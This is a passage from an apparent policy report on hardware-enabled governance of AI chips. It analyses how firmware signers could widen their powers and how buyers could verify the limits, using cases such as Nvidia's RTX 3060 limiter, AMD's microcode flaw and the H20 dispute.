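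The Pixel 2's wipe would add little protection in a data centre. The H100 already erases its memory when it resets into confidential mode, and owners usually have other copies of their model weights. The greater risk to owners is that new firmware will read the data they load next. An owner could keep the weights encrypted in storage and release the key only to a chip whose attestation shows an approved firmware version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe key-management services that release data only to code that has passed attestation. The owner should keep its own list of approved versions, because relying on the chipmaker's list would make the owner's consent meaningless.

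Google wired Titan M directly to the phone's side buttons so that a remote attacker cannot fake a button press. A data centre could similarly have a physical switch on each rack that must be on before any chip in the rack accepts new firmware. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 switches. If each switch took a minute to reach and turn, turning them all would take about 23 hours of staff time. That is manageable for a planned update but could be too slow for an urgent security fix.

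Any consent requirement lets the owner refuse code but does not help the owner understand it. Refusing can also harm the owner, particularly if the oversight body makes the next licence conditional on the update. Consent therefore works best alongside fixed limits, which still apply after the owner has agreed.

### Which powers a repair needs

The earlier permission table allowed the vendor key to install firmware and send out fault reports, but not to read memory or send out any other data. Whether a chipmaker could work within those limits depends on the repair.

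| Task of the firmware | What it must control | What the chip could keep out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks, voltage and cooling | A few settings and sensors | Memory, network links and keys |
| Memory timing | The memory controller's settings | The contents of memory |
| Erasing memory between users | When to start the erasure | All reading, if a fixed circuit writes the zeros |
| Reporting faults | An error code and an address | The data at that address |
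| Encrypted links | When to start and end a session | The keys |
| Dividing memory among programs | The map of which program uses which addresses | Very little |

For the first five tasks, the designer could remove the firmware's access to the owner's data and still let the chipmaker fix most faults. Some of these tasks need careful timing. For example, a chip could lock its memory settings before the owner's data arrives, but Courbot notes that Nvidia's start-up script must also run when the GPU wakes from suspension. The designer would therefore have to let the chip select from settings it had already checked, or keep a restricted script available after the lock.

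Memory allocation is the hardest task to confine. The firmware may never need to read a program's data, but whoever controls the memory map can assign the same memory to a second program, which can then read it. A fixed circuit could block reassignment of any page of memory until it had erased the page. This would prevent simple theft but complicate legitimate sharing, such as when two programs use the same copy of a model. The circuit would need to verify that the owner had approved the sharing.

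A chipmaker could avoid some of this difficulty by moving allocation back to the driver. NVIDIA says the driver traditionally performed the tasks that the GSP now handles, and that moving them to the GSP can improve performance because the GSP has faster access to the GPU's internal hardware. Moving allocation back would therefore probably reduce performance somewhat. The chipmaker would still write most of the driver, but the code would run on a computer that the owner controls. The owner could inspect the open-source parts, block the driver's access to the outside network, or use a different driver if one existed.

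These limits would prevent some firmware repairs. If a circuit that handles the owner's data proved faulty, the chipmaker might normally have firmware process the data instead. Firmware that can't access the data couldn't do this, so the owner would need a driver fix or a replacement chip. Engineers would also have to diagnose faults from error codes and addresses, or ask the owner to reproduce the problem with non-sensitive data.

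A fixed circuit could limit the harm from bad clock and voltage settings by rejecting any outside a range the chipmaker measured at the factory. But chips change as they age, and a range wide enough to allow for this might also include settings that cause occasional errors.

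## Whether a signer can widen the limits after sale

The limits on each signing key protect a chip's owner only if they last as long as the chip, which a data centre may keep for years. Widening is any change that gives a key more power than it had when the owner bought the chip. A fixed list of permitted commands stops a signer from adding a command to its own entry, but the signer might still gain power through replaceable code, unburnt fuses, a design mistake or a new model of chip. Two signers could also combine their legitimate powers, and the chip would accept what they signed because each command would be within its signer's limits.

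### The safety problem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether any sequence of permitted steps could give a party a right it did not have before. They called this the safety problem.

Their model is a table. Each row stands for a party, each column for something that needs protection, and each cell lists the party's rights over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out basic operations, such as adding a right, deleting one, or creating a new row or column. A command leaks a right *r* if it puts *r* into a cell that did not already contain it. For a starting table *Q₀*:

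safe(*Q₀*, *r*) = no sequence of commands starting from *Q₀* ever leaks *r*

A right has leaked even if the same command deletes it a moment later, because a program could copy a file in between. By the same standard, a chip that opened its debug port for one second would have leaked the right to read memory.

For a governed AI chip, the table would have a row each for the owner and the two signers, the vendor and the oversight body. The buyer wants to know whether "read memory" can ever appear in either signer's row. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted parties from the table before running the test, because otherwise the answer is "unsafe" whenever a trusted party could grant the right, even if it won't. An owner can always give away its own data, so the buyer should remove the owner's row. Both signers' rows should stay, because the buyer wants to know what the signers could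 do together.

No procedure can solve the safety problem for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that a protection system can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of parties represents the machine's memory, their rights represent the symbols in it, and the commands change the rights as the machine would change the symbols. The system leaks a particular right only if the machine reaches its final state, and no procedure can predict for every machine whether it will.

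This construction needs commands that keep adding new parties. If no command can create anything, the problem is always solvable, though probably in exponential time in the worst case. It is also solvable when every command performs only one basic operation. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in part of the 1976 analysis of such systems and published a corrected proof. Harrison and colleagues considered these systems too simple to be realistic, but researchers soon found a more useful case. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety a computer can check in time proportional to the system's size.

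These results favour small, fixed sets of commands. A policy key that can only add to a usage allowance has no command that changes anyone's rights, so its row of permissions never changes. Even if the permission list for two keys and six commands were changeable, its twelve bits would allow only 4,096 lists, and a computer could check them all almost instantly. Adding 64 unburnt fuses would raise the number of combinations to about 10²³, far too many to check one by one. But if burning a fuse can only remove powers, and no command depends on a power being absent, the inspector needs to check only the starting list.

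The vendor key is harder to analyse because installing firmware can replace the commands, which Harrison and colleagues assumed stay the same. The inspector can assume that the firmware will do everything it is able to do, and check that no command can change the limits on it.

### A limit that its own signer undid

Nvidia's graphics cards provide a well-documented example of a limit in updatable code. In early 2021, people were buying the cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for running calculations, and gamers could not find enough of them. Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the software drivers for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and halve its speed.

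The RTX 3060's limit on mining failed within three weeks of the card's launch. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that Nvidia released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already in circulation and had no expiry date, so owners could keep using them. Some other checks for mining continued to work.

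In April, Nvidia announced that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require driver 466.27 or newer. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that the company had burned one or two fuses in the new chips so that they would refuse older start-up firmware and, in turn, older drivers. The faulty driver, 470.05, was older than 466.27 despite its higher number. A chip that compared only these numbers would have accepted the faulty driver, so a minimum-version rule needs a separate counter that rises with every security fix.

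Nvidia removed the limit altogether in October 2022 with driver 522.25. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* measured an increase from 75 million to over 103 million calculations per second on one card. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), the release notes did not mention the change.

The limiter restricted owners rather than Nvidia, and two of these three changes helped owners who wanted to mine. But Nvidia could have used the same route to tighten the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports the company's 2021 assurance, which was a statement of policy, and nothing in the reports suggests that a circuit enforced it. Owners discovered the unannounced change because their cards ran faster, but a new function that quietly read their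 data might not affect speed.

### Approval rules that can rewrite themselves

Signers can also widen their powers by changing the rule for accepting updates. Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* scheme allows this, since an update can change the list of authorised signers or the approval logic, including the number *k* of signatures required.

Suppose five governments, A to E, share control of a chip, and an update needs three signatures. The rule could change as follows:

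1. A, B and C sign an update that removes D and E from the list and lowers the requirement to two signatures.
2. A and B sign a second update that removes C.
3. A and B can now install any firmware they like, and the other three have no say.

A buyer who accepted the chip because D was an ally would lose that protection at the first step, without anyone breaking the rules.

To prevent this, the designer could put the list and the number *k* in the circuit layout. But treaties gain and lose members, and a government that left would keep its vote for the life of the chip. The designer could instead use fuses that can raise *k* but never lower it. This would stop a small group from taking over. But a group that raised *k* to five would give every government a veto, and a single lost key could then end all updates.

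The signers might also send an update that widens the limits to only one data centre. Petrie and Aarne note that anyone can prove that a party signed an update by showing the signature, but that proving a party did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key. An owner who checks a public log of updates therefore cannot be sure that it is complete. A chip could refuse any update that comes without proof that it is in the log, but this check would have to be in ROM, because an update could otherwise remove it.

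### Fuses, reserved commands and test modes

Chipmakers often leave room for later changes. Some fuses remain unburnt, some command codes have no meaning yet, and the factory needs test modes.

Reserved commands are the easiest of these to make safe. An eight-bit command code has 256 possible values, so a chip with six commands must reject the other 250, and an inspector can check that the circuit does so. If the circuit instead passes an unknown code to firmware, a later firmware release could give that code a meaning. Intel's licences for optional processor features had reserved fields of this kind.

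With fuses, the inspector has to check whether each change narrows or widens what a signer can do, since Caliptra has some fuses that retire a key and one that lets old firmware run again. The designer could leave spare fuses unconnected, or the factory could burn those that might widen a power before the chip ships. The chip should also report its fuse state in its attestation, so the owner can see whether anyone has changed the fuses.

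Test modes should close permanently before sale. If engineers need to be able to reopen a test mode, the buyer should count everything it permits among the signer's powers, even if the circuit erases the owner's data first.

### A flaw in the check itself

A design mistake can give someone a power that nobody intended to grant. In February 2025, AMD and Google disclosed such a mistake in how several generations of AMD server processors check microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a fault in how the processor's ROM checks signatures, which could allow someone with administrator rights to load malicious microcode.

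The fault threatened the secrecy of confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to protect a customer's data from the server's administrator. An administrator could have gained a power that should have required AMD's key. Unlike the other routes to widening the limits, this one needs no signer. Permission lists and vote counts provide no protection if the chip accepts messages that the right key never signed.

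Google's researchers reported the fault on 25 September 2024, and AMD fixed it on 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability* (2025). The companies waited until 3 February to disclose it, to give customers time to install the fix. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD SB-7033 CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* describes a further AMD bulletin in March, and Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists security notices from June. Nobody can rewrite ROM, so AMD presumably fixed the fault through a part of the processor it could still change. A chip with more fixed parts would offer fewer ways to make such a repair.

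### The next generation of chips

A limit in the circuit layout applies only to chips with that layout. A data centre operator that replaces its chips every few years will have to examine the limits again each time. The product name may not show which layout a chip has, since Nvidia told Smith that it would not label the revised RTX 3060 cards differently from the old ones.

A designer might also give later chips a more powerful policy key for good reasons. Petrie suggests that future versions of the embedded off-switch could permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads, and could log the computations they allow. The policy key would then control what the owner may compute as well as how much, and the circuits beside the owner's data would need more information about that data.

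An owner can refuse to buy new chips, but this becomes difficult if the old chips stop working with the new ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that updated chips could be set not to share advanced models with any chip that cannot prove it runs a later firmware release. A new generation of chips could exclude older generations in the same way. The old chips would keep their original limits, but their owner would have to accept the new chips' limits to take part in the latest work.

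### How two narrow powers combine

Petrie and Aarne want the signers of a guarantee processor's firmware to be able to enforce updates, and they suggest that each licence could name a minimum firmware version. The chip would then apply this test:

run = licence is valid AND installed version ≥ minimum version

If updates were voluntary, an owner could escape a new restriction by never installing the update. *International Security Applications* describes a subtler problem, in which one state delays an update until the others have installed it and is then the only one able to break the new rules.

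But the minimum version also connects the policy key to the vendor key. Suppose that the policy key can only grant or withhold computing time, that the vendor key can only sign firmware, and that the owner may decline any update. The chip is running version 11:

1. The vendor signs version 12, which contains a function the owner does not want.
2. The owner declines it.
3. The oversight body starts to issue licences with a minimum version of 12.
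4. The owner's remaining allowance runs out, and the chip stops.
5. The owner installs version 12 to get the chip working again.
6. The chip raises its rollback counter, so the owner can never return to version 11.

Each signer has used only powers it had at the time of sale, and the permission list is unchanged. Together, though, the signers can make the owner install code, which neither could do alone. The owner can still decline updates, but only by giving up use of the chips. If each chip earned $2 an hour, an owner with 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million a day by refusing.

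The table of rights in the safety problem omits this pressure to accept updates unless the analyst adds it. If the owner's row contains the right to decline an update, that right counts as secure in the model because no command deletes it. It would be better to test which updates the owner can decline and still use the chip.

If version 12 of the vendor's firmware could read the owner's memory, the two signers could take the owner's data by using their power to withhold licences. If a fixed circuit blocks the firmware from that memory, they can still force the owner to accept a bad cooling program or a needless restriction, but they cannot obtain the data this way.

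Firmware that expires can produce a similar result with only one key, because whoever signs the firmware can stop the chips by not signing a replacement. If a governed AI chip let the vendor set expiry dates, the vendor would gain the policy key's power to withhold use.

### When a court wants a signature

The two signers would not have to conspire, since a government might order one or both of them to act. The best-known attempt to compel a technology company to write and sign special software took place in 2016. On 16 February, a US federal court ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone that investigators had seized under a warrant. The order, in the copy on the website of the U.S. Department of Justice, required three functions:

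- The software would bypass or disable the feature that could erase the phone's data automatically.
- The FBI would be able to submit passcodes electronically.
- The software would add no delay between attempts beyond any that came from Apple's hardware.

The order suggested that Apple could provide a signed software file that would run from the phone's temporary memory. According to a case summary by Choi (2017), Apple objected that this would create a backdoor to all such phones that others could exploit. On 28 March, the government told the court that it had accessed the data and no longer needed Apple's help. The next day, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016) cancelled the original order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot. The court therefore never settled whether it could force Apple to sign the software.

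The third function is particularly relevant to hardware-fixed limits. The court could ask Apple to remove a delay in software because Apple could do so with its signature alone. The order did not require Apple to remove any delay in the hardware. A court could likewise order an AI chipmaker to sign firmware that reads a customer's model weights, but if the firmware had no path to the weights, complying would not produce them.

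A foreign buyer may have less protection than Apple's customers did. Apple opposed the order publicly, with support from Google, Microsoft and other companies. A government might issue a secret order to a chipmaker, and the buyer might have no right to challenge the order in that government's courts.

### Licences that cannot name a version

The simplest remedy for the combined case is to leave the version field out of the licence. Petrie's embedded off-switch already omits it, because its licences only add to a usage allowance. Without that field, the chip cannot automatically refuse to run under old firmware.

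The oversight body could still make the same demand outside the chip, for example by asking for the chip's attestation before it signs each licence and refusing to sign if the attestation shows version 11. Removing the field therefore does not end the pressure, but makes it more visible and means it takes more work to apply.

A stronger version would also prevent the oversight body from learning which firmware a chip runs. The chip could authenticate its report with a secret it shares only with the owner. The owner could then trust the report, but it would prove nothing to anyone else because the owner could have written it. An oversight body could not use such a report to verify the chip's behaviour, so this version would suit a simple limit on hours much better than rules about workloads.

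If the oversight body must be able to require security fixes, the designer could have the circuit compare the minimum version in the licence only with the version of the small program that handles licences. That program would have no access to the owner's data and no control over the rest of the chip. The oversight body could then force a repair to its own mechanism, but the owner would still choose which version of the vendor's other firmware to run.

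A notice period might also help. The chip could ignore a new minimum until it had run for another 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks of continuous use, giving the owner time to examine the update or object to it. Owners who wanted an urgent fix could still install it at once. But an owner who wanted to exploit a security hole would also have 12 weeks to do so, which an oversight body might find unacceptable.

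### Rules that bind later rules

Some proposals would let signers change the rules, but only in certain ways. Petrie and Aarne say that a commitment not to deploy certain updates would require some structure in the guarantee logic that can't be modified. They acknowledge that this would reduce the system's ability to enforce future rules, which is the main reason for making it flexible.

The structure could contain rules about the content of later rules. *International Security Applications* suggests that this would make voting systems more acceptable to states that fear being outvoted, but warns that it would be technically difficult. It would be especially hard to write a precise rule against favouring or harming particular states. For example, a majority might pass a rule that slows down one type of chip used mainly in one country, without mentioning the country.

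A designer would have better luck with rules about numbers. Suppose the chip must never allow the limit on a training run to fall below 10²⁵ operations. A fixed circuit could enforce this by replacing any lower number:

limit = max(proposed limit, 10²⁵)

The minimum protects the owner only if it reaches the circuit that enforces it. If updatable code can stop the chip for some other reason, the signers can bypass the minimum by writing a different rule into that code.

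### Ratchets

A ratchet lets limits change in only one direction. For the buyer of a governed AI chip, limits on the owner should only loosen, while limits on what each signing key can do should only tighten.

*International Security Applications* discusses the first kind, in which rules can only become more permissive. Signers would have no way to force updates, and owners would install only those that benefited them, so the chip would not need to compare two complex programs to judge whether a new rule was looser. But this relies on the owner's judgement. An update could permit larger training runs and also contain a hidden function, and an owner who wanted the larger runs might accept the hidden function too.

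The report gives several reasons why a ratchet may be a poor choice for an oversight body:

- It could not start with permissive rules and tighten them when evidence of a new danger appeared.
- It could not add a new kind of enforcement later.
- It could not force owners to fix security flaws in the original firmware, including flaws that let them evade the rules.

A ratchet would therefore have to start with very strict rules. The report describes a scenario in which a major AI accident creates support for banning all workloads above a moderate size, then adding exceptions for those known to be safe. Even then, better algorithms might eventually make workloads below the threshold dangerous, and the oversight body could not lower it.

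A rule that the keys' own powers can only shrink is easier to build, because a burned fuse cannot be restored. The designer could provide one fuse for each command a key may authorise, and burning that fuse would permanently remove the command. The chip would need to restrict who can burn these fuses, or an attacker could disable the chip by burning them.

### A guaranteed baseline of use

Another defence is a minimum level of computing that no signer can take away. If the current rules expired or the owner rejected an update, the chip would return to a restrictive baseline instead of stopping. *International Security Applications* compares this to a bill of rights, because people could always run sufficiently small computations and nobody could censor small models everywhere.

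A baseline would weaken the pressure in the combined case. An owner who refused version 12 would keep part of the chip's performance and could continue some work while negotiating. States might also accept majority voting more readily if losing a vote did not mean losing all use of their chips.

Petrie and Aarne find it difficult to choose how much performance to guarantee. If the level is too high, the oversight body loses much of its influence over what owners do, and if it is too low, the guarantee has almost no value. The same percentage also leaves large owners with far more computing power than small ones. At 1% of normal performance, 100,000 chips could do as much work as 1,000 unrestricted ones, while a laboratory with 50 chips would have the equivalent of half a chip. The designer might therefore need to limit how many chips can work together as well as how fast each one runs.

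According to *International Security Applications*, major states would probably refuse to accept a baseline that kept them out of frontier AI research indefinitely, and the feature would likely be very challenging to build into early versions. A baseline also has to remain available even when every signer objects. If it depends on replaceable firmware, whoever signs that firmware can remove it.

### The price of a part nobody can change

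Whatever prevents a signer from widening a limit also prevents an engineer from repairing it. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside of a fixed baseline, because a security flaw in the baseline would be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation. An owner who benefits from the flaw has little reason to cooperate.

The consequences depend on how the fixed circuit fails. If it rejects valid licences, it could stop chips that owners have paid for. Petrie recognises this risk in the embedded off-switch and expects the methods chip designers use for other circuits to reduce it. If the circuit accepts false licences, the oversight body loses control. If it allows the vendor's firmware into protected memory, the buyer loses the protection that justified the design, and every chip with the same layout has the same fault.

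Correcting an error in the fixed parts would have to wait for new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in changes would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. AMD, by contrast, fixed its signature flaw in less than three months. That difference is a strong reason to keep the fixed parts small enough to examine thoroughly before manufacture.

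The designer can also allow repairs that only remove powers. If inspectors found a fault in one command, the chipmaker could burn a fuse to disable that command without gaining any new ability. This would work for a faulty status-report command but not for the command that grants computing time, since disabling that would stop the chip. The designer could include a second, independently designed licence checker as a spare, but inspectors would then have to examine both.

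The next table applies these findings to the main limits on a governed AI chip.

| Limit | Where it lives | Who can widen it | What the owner would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that each key may authorise | Circuit layout | Nobody on existing chips, except through a flaw; the designer on later chips | Possibly nothing from the product name |
| The same list of commands | Updatable firmware | Whoever can sign the firmware | A new version, but perhaps not the change inside it |
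| Number of signatures for an update | Updatable approval code | Enough current signers to pass an update | A new signer list, if the chip reports it |
| Settings not yet final | Unburnt fuses | Whoever controls the burning | A changed fuse report, if the chip provides one |
| Ban on factory access | Lifecycle circuit and fuses | Anyone who can return the chip to a test mode | A reset and erased memory, if the design requires them |
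| Owner's right to decline firmware | Update procedure | The two signers together, by withholding licences | A demand to update, followed by a stopped chip |
| Boundary around vendor firmware | Fixed masks and firewalls | Nobody on existing chips, except through a flaw | Possibly nothing if someone exploits a flaw |
| Guaranteed baseline of use | Fixed circuit | Nobody can lower it on existing chips, except through a flaw | Less computing than the chip's specification promises |

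## What buyers can check and what they still fear

A limit that no signer can widen will reassure a buyer only if it covers what the buyer is afraid of and the buyer can confirm that the chip has it. Foreign buyers of governed AI chips have three main fears, which correspond to the three kinds of security violation in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper:

- Spying, in which a signer obtains model weights, training data or users' queries.
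- Sabotage, in which the chip gives wrong results on purpose.
- Shutdown, in which a signer stops the chip or slows it down.

| Limit | Spying | Sabotage | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy key that can only grant or withhold computing time | Gives the key no way to read data, though requests for licences might carry hidden data | Gives the key no command that alters results, though licensing only part of a chip might corrupt them | No protection |
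| Fixed boundary around the vendor's firmware | Keeps the firmware out of the owner's memory | Stops direct changes to data, but bad voltage settings could still cause errors | No protection |
| Owner's consent to updates | Helps if the owner can recognise a bad update | Helps if the owner can recognise a bad update | Little, because the signers can make the next licence conditional on the update |
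| Guaranteed baseline of use | No protection | No protection | Reduces the loss |

Keys that can only restrict a chip's use help most with a buyer's fear of spying, which may be the main concern of a laboratory that trains its own models. A company that rents out chips by the hour may be more afraid of a shutdown, and these keys still let the oversight body shut its chips down.

Buyers can test protection against shutdown fairly easily. They can check a guaranteed baseline by no longer loading licences on a few chips and measuring how much work those chips still do. They cannot use this test to predict whether the oversight body will refuse a licence in five years.

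### Catching wrong results

An owner can look for sabotage by repeating some of the work on another manufacturer's chips. Suppose a training run has a million steps, and malicious firmware corrupts 100 of them. If the owner saves the inputs and outputs of every step and repeats a random share *r* of the steps, the chance of repeating at least one corrupted step is:

1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰

Repeating 1% of the steps gives a 63% chance of catching the sabotage, and repeating 5% gives more than 99%. The extra computing is manageable, but storing the data for every step of a large run might not be.

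The comparison is also inexact, because different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. The results from two untampered chips can therefore differ in the last few digits. The owner has to allow for small differences, and a careful saboteur could keep the errors within that allowance.

IFP, a US think tank that supports hardware-enabled verification, argues that a mechanism that checks workloads could detect or prevent sabotage by confirming that a training run matches the developer's specifications. Some of the circuits that enforce the oversight body's rules would then also protect the buyer. But the guarantee processor has to read the workload to do this, so the buyer would have to accept a greater risk of spying.

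### Testing commands and reading the design

A buyer can get evidence most easily by testing the finished chip. With help from the signers, the buyer could send it validly signed commands that it ought to refuse and confirm that it refuses them. If commands have an eight-bit code, the buyer can try all 256 codes.

Testing can find mistakes, but it is very unlikely to find a well-hidden function, which might respond only to a secret value. If a dishonest designer made the receiver look for one particular 128-bit number in the nonce field, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

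The buyer therefore needs to see the design so its own engineers can trace the connections from the command receiver. IFP proposes that researchers develop the hardware in public so outside experts can look for backdoors. It estimates that a prototype would take three years and cost about $30 million.

The engineers would need more than the receiver's published design, because they also have to trace indirect routes through other circuits. A chipmaker that will not publish its whole processor design could show the relevant parts to inspectors under a confidentiality agreement, but then buyers would have to trust the inspectors.

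Reviewers can also miss a weakness even when they can see the whole design. Aarne and Petrie give two US encryption standards as examples, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, because people have speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened both. They suggest that rival states could design a chip together and make the engineers justify every detail, such as an odd constant or an unnecessary wire, before it goes into the design. They think a new joint design may be especially necessary for tamper-proof casings, because physical protection is a less developed science and an existing casing is harder to verify than existing logic.

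### Photographing the chips

Even if a design is trustworthy, the factory may not have built it. Inspectors can take a finished chip apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout files. They can also use the pictures to check whether a public key built into the layout belongs to the agreed signer. This destroys the chip, so the buyer can only examine a sample.

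How large the sample must be depends on how many chips an attacker has altered. If the attacker has altered a share *f* of a large delivery, and the inspectors choose *n* chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

*The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 smuggled chips were worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. The next table uses an assumed price of $40,000 per chip and leaves out the cost of the laboratory work.

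| Share of chips altered | Sample needed for a 95% chance | Value of the chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About $1.2 million |
| 1% | 299 | About $12 million |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About $120 million |

An order of 100,000 chips would cost $4 billion at that price, so a buyer could afford to destroy 299 of them. A sample of that size protects well against an attacker who needs to alter many chips, for example to steal a large model through a slow hidden channel, but poorly against one who needs to alter only one. If a single altered chip could leak the key to an encrypted model, even a sample of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including it.

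The buyer has to choose the sample after delivery, because a dishonest manufacturer, if allowed to choose, would submit only clean chips. Buyers could share the cost of checking a common design, but each would still need to sample its own delivery in case the factory had altered only the chips meant for one country.

These calculations assume that inspectors can recognise an altered chip from photographs, which is far from certain. At four transistors to a gate, an Nvidia H100 has about 20 billion logic gates. If the comparison software wrongly flagged one gate in a million, inspectors would have 20,000 false alarms to examine on every chip. Some alterations may also be hard to see, because a factory can leave the wiring unchanged and alter how a transistor behaves by changing the trace amounts of other elements in the silicon.

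A designer can make inspection easier by putting the command receiver in its own area of the chip, with only a few wires crossing the boundary. Inspectors could then examine that boundary closely on every chip in the sample. They would still have to search the rest of the chip for circuits that spy on the owner without using the receiver.

Photographs cannot reveal a backdoor that is in the layout files, because the chip will match the files. A buyer who distrusts both the designer and the factory needs the design review as well as the photographs.

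### Processors from rival makers

Another approach is to avoid relying on any one maker. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, each designed and manufactured by a different bloc to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. If one processor replaces a status report with stolen data, the other still produces the correct report, and the mismatch reveals the substitution.

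Countries outside both blocs could also benefit, because they would need to trust only that the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the cost to be tolerable if security is a small part of the chip's price, and give an increase from 5% to 10% as an example.

The arrangement has several weak points. Both processors follow the same specification, so they would share any flaw in it. Two honest processors would produce different random nonces, so they would have to generate each nonce together. Some mechanism also has to compare the outputs, and neither bloc would want the other to control it. Aarne and Petrie suggest enclosing this mechanism in several nested protective casings made by different blocs.

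Redundancy also makes the device easier to shut down. If it locks down whenever the processors' outputs differ, either bloc can stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The designer could choose a different rule for licences, with the following results.

| Rule for running | One bloc refuses to license the chip | One bloc's processor approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Both processors must approve | The chip stops | The other processor still enforces the limit |
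| Either processor may approve | The chip keeps running | Nobody enforces the limit |

A buyer who fears shutdown would prefer the second rule, but an oversight body would almost certainly reject it. With more than two blocs, the designer could require a majority, but each bloc would then need to supply a processor that fits into the same device.

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the protection for the other's chips. Bloc A would make the casings for bloc B's chips and would have a strong incentive to make them tough. They think this could work for casings but probably not for the guarantee processor, because bloc A might hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict bloc B's chips.

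### Attestation and the maker's keys

A buyer cannot photograph a chip and then use it, but can ask a working chip for an attestation. The buyer sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report of its firmware and settings. The chip also provides a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key. The buyer's software accepts the report if two signatures pass:

accept = Verify(maker's public key, certificate) AND Verify(chip's public key, report and nonce)

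This helps detect changes such as a new firmware version or a burnt fuse. The buyer can also record every chip's public key on delivery to spot later substitutes.

However, the first signature depends entirely on the maker's private key. Whoever holds that key could create a new key pair on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate for it and use the pair to produce any report they liked. The buyer's software would accept the reports as coming from a genuine chip, even though no such chip exists. A government that can order a chipmaker to sign firmware could presumably order it to sign a certificate too.

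IFP suggests using a physically unclonable key, which the chip derives from tiny variations in its own silicon. The manufacturer would then not need to choose the chip's private key or keep a copy. But the buyer would still rely on the manufacturer's certificate to know that the key came from a real chip.

Attestation also covers code and settings rather than wiring. If two chips had identical firmware and fuses, but one had an extra wire from the policy key's receiver to the owner's memory, both would send the same report. Attestation can therefore help show that a chip's settings haven't changed since delivery, but evidence that a hardware-fixed limit exists has to come from the design and the photographs.

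### The H20 dispute and the Clipper chip

In 2025, the dispute over built-in controls reached Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. In May, US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exporters verify where advanced chips are. In July, the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the tracking legislation appeared to have increased the Chinese authorities' concerns.

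Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, stating that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The company argues that a built-in control would help hackers, create a single point of failure, and damage trust in US technology. It accepts optional software that the user controls, but compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

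The dealer's remote control in this comparison is like a restrict-only key, because it cannot listen to the passengers or steer the car. Nvidia still objects to it. Limiting a policy key to granting and withholding computing time would not answer this objection, which is to the power to withhold.

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies only partly to the off-switch, whose licences run out unless the oversight body renews them. A thief who stole the policy key could use it to keep chips running without permission, but not to stop them, because the circuits accept no stop command. The more serious danger is that hackers could keep the service that issues licences offline long enough to stop every chip that depends on it.

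Nvidia also cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government could obtain the keys through escrow, meaning that a trusted party held copies. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the backdoor's existence undermined users' confidence. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the encryption algorithm was secret, and the government abandoned the programme after a fierce backlash.

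Clipper let the government read encrypted communications, which a restrict-only key is supposed to rule out. A public design that outsiders can inspect would also avoid the secrecy that made Clipper hard to trust. Both differences address only the fear of spying. Clipper is a better precedent for Nvidia's broader point that customers may reject a product because a government has any special power over it, however carefully engineers have designed that power.

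Chinese customers' behaviour after the H20 dispute is difficult to interpret. In January 2026, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner relayed. Reuters described this as a shift in position, as Beijing balanced its need for AI chips against support for its own industry. But by August, Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to a Reuters article in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

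US export rules, Chinese purchasing policy and the progress of Chinese chipmakers all affected sales during the same period, so the low sales do not show that fear of backdoors drove customers away. The H200 approval also does not show that Nvidia's denial had convinced anyone.

### Tracking is not a limit on a key

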